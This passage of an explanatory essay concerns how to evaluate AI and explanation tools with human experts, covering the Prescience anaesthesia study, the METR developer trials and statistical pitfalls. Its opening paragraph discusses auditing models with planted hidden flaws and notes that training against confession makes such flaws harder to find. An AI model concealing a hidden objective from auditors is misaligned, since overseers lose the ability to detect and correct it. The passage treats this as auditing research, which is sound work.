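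An audit tool's success rate also depends partly on how researchers plant the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models were easier to audit if they had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents rather than from demonstrations. More thorough training against confession made auditing harder. Nobody knows which of these training methods, if any, resembles the way a flaw arises by accident in ordinary training. A tool that fails on the easy models is probably not worth using on real ones, but success on the hard models is weaker evidence, because an accidental flaw may be harder to find in a way that none of the methods reproduces.

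### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

Studies with planted flaws test whether an auditor can find a flaw without being told what it is. Other studies give interpretability tools a narrower task and compare them with the simplest method that could do it. Much of this work concerns sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. People can label many of these features with a concept, such as a place or a tone of voice.

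*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, tested sparse autoencoders on probing, in which a simple classifier reads a model's internal activity to detect a property of the text. The tests used more than 100 datasets and four difficult conditions: little training data, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test cases that differed from the training cases. If the autoencoders' features correspond to real concepts, they should help most when data are scarce or unreliable.

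Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped on a single dataset. But when the researchers added them to a set of ordinary classifiers and picked the best method for each dataset, the results were not consistently better than with the ordinary classifiers alone. Sparse autoencoders also seemed good at exposing mislabelled data and misleading patterns, until the researchers got similar results with simpler baselines.

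*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept in a text and for steering a model so that a concept appeared in its answers, using two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than every method that altered the model. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

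Both studies are functionally-grounded, and both use tasks in which someone has already named the concept. That favours ordinary methods, which can learn directly from labelled examples. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no labels, so a list of features to browse might be more useful. Some of the successful auditors in the study by Marks and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, but auditors also found the hidden objective with other methods. It is therefore plausible but unproven that sparse autoencoders help with discovery. A fair test would compare auditors who have a sparse autoencoder with auditors who spend the same hours on prompts and training data.

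### Does research into model internals have to be useful?

Many researchers who study a model's internal activity would object that these comparisons overlook the purpose of their research, which is to learn how the model works. That knowledge may have no use for years. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this objection. They criticize methods that claim to help someone, but exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim had also listed science among the situations that call for explanations.

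The exemption could cover a lot of work. Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, a group that includes sparse autoencoders, and 19% with the internal mechanisms of models, with some overlap. Exempting every such paper would be too generous, because many researchers justify their work by its promise for safety or debugging. Repeated failures against simple baselines make that promise less convincing, though they don't prove that a line of research is worthless.

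Researchers who aim only at understanding can still test their claims. Suppose a researcher claims that a certain feature makes a model refuse dangerous requests. The researcher can switch the feature off, see whether the refusals stop, and compare the result with switching off other features at random. This test needs no users because the claim is only about the model. If the researcher also claims that the feature will help companies find unsafe models, testing that claim requires an experiment in which some auditors can use the feature and others can't.

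## When does a study with real experts still mislead?

Researchers can recruit working professionals, give them their real task and still credit a tool with an effect it didn't have. Rebalanced data and an accuracy score that ignored the cost of mistakes made the first fraud study's results harder to interpret, but other problems can remain even after researchers fix both.

### No arm with the prediction alone

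Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, tested a system called Prescience. It predicts hypoxaemia, a harmful fall in blood oxygen, and lists the features that raise or lower the risk, such as the patient's weight or the volume of each breath. Five practising anaesthesiologists estimated the risk using data from recorded operations. They made 198 estimates for a whole operation before it began and 523 for the next five minutes of an operation under way. For about half the cases, they also saw Prescience's prediction and explanation.

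The researchers scored the estimates by AUC, the probability that a doctor gives a higher risk to a random case that led to hypoxaemia than to a random case that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Estimate | Doctors alone | Doctors with prediction and explanation | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole operation | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

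The doctors clearly did better with the predictions and explanations, but the predictions alone could have produced the whole gain. A doctor who ignored the explanations and copied every predicted risk would have scored 0.83 and 0.81, higher than the doctors scored with both. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore conclude that the study provides no evidence about what the explanations added.

Lundberg and colleagues observe that when doctors departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. This suggests that the explanations didn't make doctors good at spotting bad predictions. But doctors who saw only the prediction might have departed from it even more often, in which case the explanations helped. The researchers could have tested this without recruiting more doctors by dividing the cases into three sets and showing the prediction alone for one of them.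 Each doctor would then have made about 174 five-minute estimates in each condition instead of about 260.

### Too few experts

Lundberg and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001 for both gains. They calculated these p-values by resampling the cases, not the doctors. The gains would therefore probably recur if the same five doctors saw new cases, but the p-values provide little evidence about how a sixth doctor would do.

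One person's decisions tend to resemble each other, because some people are more careful or more suspicious than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between people. If each expert works in only one arm and makes *m* decisions, the design effect measures how much information the resemblance costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

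Suppose three of the bank's analysts make 500 decisions with attributions, and three others make 500 without. Each analyst makes about 167 decisions. If ρ is 0.02:

design effect = 1 + (166.7 − 1) × 0.02 = 4.31

effective decisions per arm = 500 / 4.31 = 116

At a ρ of 0.02, the 500 decisions carry only as much information as about 116 independent ones. The figure would be 188 if ρ were 0.01 and 54 if it were 0.05. Collecting more decisions from the same three people would help little, because at a ρ of 0.02 the effective number of decisions can't exceed 3/0.02, or 150.

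These values of ρ are realistic in medicine. *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome* cites a median of 0.01 across 31 primary-care studies, but values above 0.05 for 44% of outcomes in 10 surgical trials. Those figures measure the similarity between patients at the same clinic or hospital, so they are only a rough guide to the similarity between one analyst's decisions.

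The formula does not apply to the fraud studies, in which all three analysts worked in every arm. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009) show in *Design effect in multicenter studies* that the design effect is 1 − ρ when each group contributes equally to both arms. Researchers then gain a little precision because they compare each person's results across conditions.

What limits such a study is generalising from three people, who may respond to explanations differently from other analysts. The 1 − ρ formula assumes that the tool has the same effect on everyone. If its effect varies, the uncertainty about the average effect has two parts:

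variance of the estimate = τ² / k + σ² / n

Here *k* is the number of experts, τ² is how much the effect varies between them, *n* is the number of decisions and σ² is the remaining variation between decisions. More decisions reduce only the second part.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, give an example comparing two kinds of MRI scan. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in AUC, researchers would need 170 cases with six radiologists or 213 with five. With three radiologists, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for any claim about readers in general. With fewer, researchers should limit their conclusions to the people they tested.

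A narrow conclusion may be all an employer needs. The three analysts in the study were the retailer's only fraud analysts, so the study covered everyone there who would have used the explanations. The results are much weaker evidence about the bank, which has different analysts.

Reviews that combine small studies have the same problem. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of AI for finding lung nodules, pooled studies in which the same radiologists read the same scans with and without AI. None of the studies published results for individual radiologists and scans, so the reviewers couldn't account for the correlation between readings, and they warn that their intervals are probably too narrow. Researchers can prevent this by publishing each expert's decision on each case.

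### Practice and fatigue

When the same experts work in every arm, the order of the arms can affect the results. In the second fraud study, analysts escalated 3.2% of purchases with TreeSHAP, the first explanation they saw, but only 1.2% with random features, which came near the end. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had become better at ignoring explanations by then, which could explain why a real explanation appeared to do worse than a meaningless one.

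Practice can substantially change experts' decisions without any new tool. In *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms*, radiologists read a training set with immediate feedback and then a second set. Their sensitivity was 11.4% higher on the second set, and their specificity was 18.5% lower. If researchers had introduced an AI system between the two sets, they might have concluded that it helped radiologists find cancers but caused more false alarms. The two sets contained different mammograms, which may explain part of the change.

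Fatigue and habit can also shift decisions within a single session. *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2.9 million readings from Norway's breast-screening programme. Radiologists flagged fewer mammograms later in a batch, both correctly and incorrectly. If researchers always tested an AI system in the second half of a session, it would appear to make radiologists less likely to flag a mammogram.

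Lundberg and colleagues controlled for order effects by showing the cases in random order and giving some doctors help on one half of the cases and the others help on the other half. No doctor saw a case twice, and practice affected both conditions about equally. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, radiologists read half of the scans with AI and half without. After a month, which gave them time to forget individual patients, they read the same scans with the conditions swapped.

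Swapping conditions can't undo everything people learn from a tool. If a radiologist learns from the AI to check a part of the lung they used to neglect, the habit may persist when the AI is switched off, and the comparison will then understate the benefit. Researchers can avoid this by assigning each person to a single arm, but then the design effect applies and they need more people.

### Decisions without consequences

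Most studies with experts use stored cases, so no customer loses money and no patient comes to harm. After the second fraud study, one analyst said it had been much less stressful than real work because there were fewer purchases to review in the time available. At least some analysts also checked the features listed in the explanations against the purchase data, which they might not have had time to do at work. Amarasinghe and colleagues think this may explain part of the delay that explanations caused. Both the delay and any benefit from checking could therefore be smaller in a live queue.

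The analysts also lacked their managers' usual instructions on how to balance speed against caution. Those instructions change with the client and the season, for instance around Black Friday. Other experts may take less care over a stored case because nobody will suffer if they are wrong, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

Stored cases also can't change in response to a decision. Prescience learned from operations in which anaesthesiologists were already working to prevent hypoxaemia, so a low predicted risk means that hypoxaemia is unlikely under normal care, not that the patient needs less care. A doctor who misunderstands this during an operation could relax and cause the hypoxaemia, but in a replay the same doctor only enters a wrong number. Lundberg and colleagues recognise that doctors' actions influence the predictions and argue that explanations help doctors notice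 this, but the replays didn't test whether they do.

The replays were also more clear-cut than ordinary surgery. For the five-minute estimates, the researchers used only moments when the patient's oxygen level had been at least 95% for ten minutes and then either fell to about 92% within five minutes or stayed at 95% or above for another ten. This left out borderline cases. About a third of the selected moments preceded hypoxaemia. From these results, Lundberg and colleagues estimated that if American doctors currently anticipate 15% of episodes, Prescience could raise the share to 30%, or 2.4 million more episodes a year. Even if that is right, doctors can't prevent every episode they anticipate.

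Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations. Nine years later, Wang, Song and Wang (2026) report in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* that hospitals have still barely adopted prediction models at the bedside. They count the lack of evidence from prospective trials among the critical gaps.

Some of the remedies take little effort. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest reminding participants to treat each case as they would at work and to aim for their usual targets. The bank could also give its analysts the normal number of payments to review per hour. It could even mix old payments with known outcomes into the live queue, so that analysts wouldn't know which decisions were tests. But only a trial on live cases can show what happens when decisions have consequences.

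### An average that hides harm

An explanation can make experts follow a model more closely. This helps when the model is right and hurts when it is wrong, and because most models are usually right, the average can improve even if experts become much worse at catching mistakes. Suppose the bank tests 1,000 payments in each arm, and its model is right about 900 of them:

| Payments | Correct decisions with score only | Correct decisions with explanation |
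|---|---|---|
| Model right (900) | 85% | 90% |
| Model wrong (100) | 60% | 30% |

Overall accuracy rises from 82.5% to 84%, because analysts get 45 more payments right in the first row and 30 fewer in the second. The bank might adopt the explanation without noticing that its analysts now miss most of the model's mistakes. If missing one of those mistakes costs twice as much as an analyst's other errors, the explanation does more harm than good. It would also lower overall accuracy if the model's own accuracy fell below about 86%, which could easily happen when thieves change their methods.

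Similarly, in the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five diagnoses did slightly, though not significantly, better on average than those without AI. But they usually accepted a wrong diagnosis that came with a wrong explanation.

Researchers should report the two rows separately, but they need enough mistakes in the test. If a model is right 90% of the time, a test of 500 payments contains only 50 mistakes, and a result of 60% on those has a margin of error of about 14 points. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a study designed to expose over-reliance, in which nine radiologists and trainees read scans with and without AI. The AI had falsely marked an aneurysm on ten of the scans, so even this study had only 90 readings with a false mark.

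The aneurysm study also shows how a study's procedure can influence reliance on the AI. The researchers first showed readers five examples in which the AI was right, partly to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original scan. Both steps probably encouraged readers to follow the AI. The results would therefore apply best to hospitals that introduce and use the system the same way.

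Adding extra mistakes has a drawback too, because experts who see a model fail every third time will soon stop trusting it and no longer behave as they do at work. A moderate number of extra mistakes is a reasonable compromise, provided the researchers then weight the two rows by how often the model is right in practice.

### Tools that improve and participants who leave

A sound result can become outdated within a year, as happened to a well-known trial with software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers for METR. Each listed real tasks from an open-source project on which they had worked for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided, task by task, whether the developer could use AI. Developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in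 AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The effect was the change in average completion time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Before starting, developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%. The developers' error is another reason to measure performance instead of asking people how well a tool works.

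The result applies to the tools of February to June 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed developers up in the same setting. METR began a follow-up with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 (METR, 2026).

| | First trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | February to June 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57, of whom 10 had been in the first trial |
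| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI (95% interval) | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning developers: −18% (−38% to +9%); new developers: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Both intervals in the follow-up include zero, so neither result establishes a speed-up on its own. The change from +19% to −18% is harder to attribute to chance, since a difference this large would occur randomly only about one time in 40 if the two estimates were independent. However, they aren't fully independent, and the ten participants who returned may have differed from the six who didn't.

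METR considers its new estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and the lower pay probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without.

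Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would cut the time by half for 30 of them and by 5% for the other 70. The true saving across all 100 tasks is 18.5%. If the developer withholds 20 of those 30 tasks from the trial, the measured saving is only 10.6%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct METR's estimate for such gaps. Under assumptions chosen to favour large effects, the estimated speed-up rose from about 6% to 20%.

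Other problems arose after the tasks were assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks on which they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest tasks, the tasks they finished would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who used AI agents also found it hard to report their time, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its data show, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that more recent models "cause material acceleration". The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about how AI affects developers now.

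Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. METR could assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, so that nobody could hold back individual tasks. But even more developers might then refuse to join, and with the same number of people the trial could detect only larger effects, because of the design effect. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which the researchers choose the tasks. Letting researchers choose would prevent developers from selecting tasks, but it would give up a main strength of the first trial, in which developers did their own work.

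### Results that don't transfer

Even a current result may not apply elsewhere. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to do a complex programming task with or without three AI features. AI made them significantly faster, by 21% according to Becker and colleagues. A year later, with different and newer tools, METR's developers were slower with AI. Progress in AI can't explain a change in that direction. The difference in setting probably explains at least part of it, since the Google engineers did a task that researchers had set, while METR's developers worked on large projects they already knew well. Paradis and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for other tools or later dates.

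Prescience would have a similar problem at a new hospital. It was trained on data from two hospitals, one of them a major trauma centre, and its predictions before an operation depended heavily on which of the two the patient was in. That information is useless at a third hospital. During an operation, which hospital the patient was in hardly affected the predictions, presumably because the patient's own measurements already reflected the differences between the hospitals. These five-minute predictions might therefore transfer better, but doctors at the new hospital would need to test them.

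Few tools have been measured both in an expert study and after deployment, so it is hard to say how often results fail to transfer. Google's mammography system comes close to having both measurements. Researchers had to reset its threshold at live sites, but they tested the system alone, so the result doesn't show how radiologists' use of it would change.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one configuration of people, task, organisation and AI system. It also advises researchers to fix the model version during a study, since an update halfway through would change what they are testing. But the supplier may have replaced that version by the time they publish. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run such trials. The solutions they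 collected include shared libraries of tasks and evaluation software that tracks versions, which both make a study easier to repeat. The bank could keep a few hundred old payments, have analysts review some of them after each model update, and repeat the full study if the results changed.

### What better trials cost

Better trials can be expensive. In METR's first trial, where tasks took about two hours each, the developers' pay alone came to roughly $74,000. If the follow-up tasks were as long, 800 of them cost about $80,000 at the lower rate of $50 an hour and would have cost $240,000 at the original $150. By paying less, METR could collect far more data for similar money, but it probably also lost some of the developers it most needed.

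Stricter standards of proof make studies more expensive. The *Principles and Guidelines* paper sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for claiming a new causal effect, while the fraud studies used 0.10. For the same 80% chance of detecting a given effect, the stricter threshold requires more than twice as many decisions. It wouldn't have helped Lundberg and colleagues, whose p-values were already far below 0.005, because a stricter threshold can't make up for a missing arm. Adding an arm with the prediction alone and balancing the order cost much less than a larger sample, so researchers should do both before paying for one.

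Acting on weak evidence can also waste experts' time. In the second fraud study, TreeSHAP added about 10 seconds to the time analysts spent on each purchase, without a detectable benefit. If the bank's analysts review 200,000 payments a year, a similar delay would take up about 556 hours. A trial with two arms of 33 hours each would take about an eighth of that, and would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of frauds caught if decisions are independent. Planning and analysis would take more time, but the bank would probably still recover the total within a year if the trial led it to reject a useless display.

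Delay is a more serious objection. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* describes a growing concern that randomised trials are too slow for AI. It argues against abandoning them, and suggests that organisations first make sure the model and the product work. The bank could also give the display to a randomly chosen half of its analysts straight away and to the rest three months later. The first half would get any benefit immediately, and the others would serve as a comparison group while they waited.

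How much evidence the bank needs before it starts depends on how easily it can reverse the decision. The bank can remove a confusing display within a day, so a small study may be enough. A hospital that lets a system influence anaesthesia can't undo an injury, so it has a much stronger reason to wait for a live trial. But waiting can also be a mistake. A company that still banned AI in 2026 because of METR's first trial probably lost time, just as one that trusted its developers' impressions in early 2025 may have paid for tools that slowed them down.
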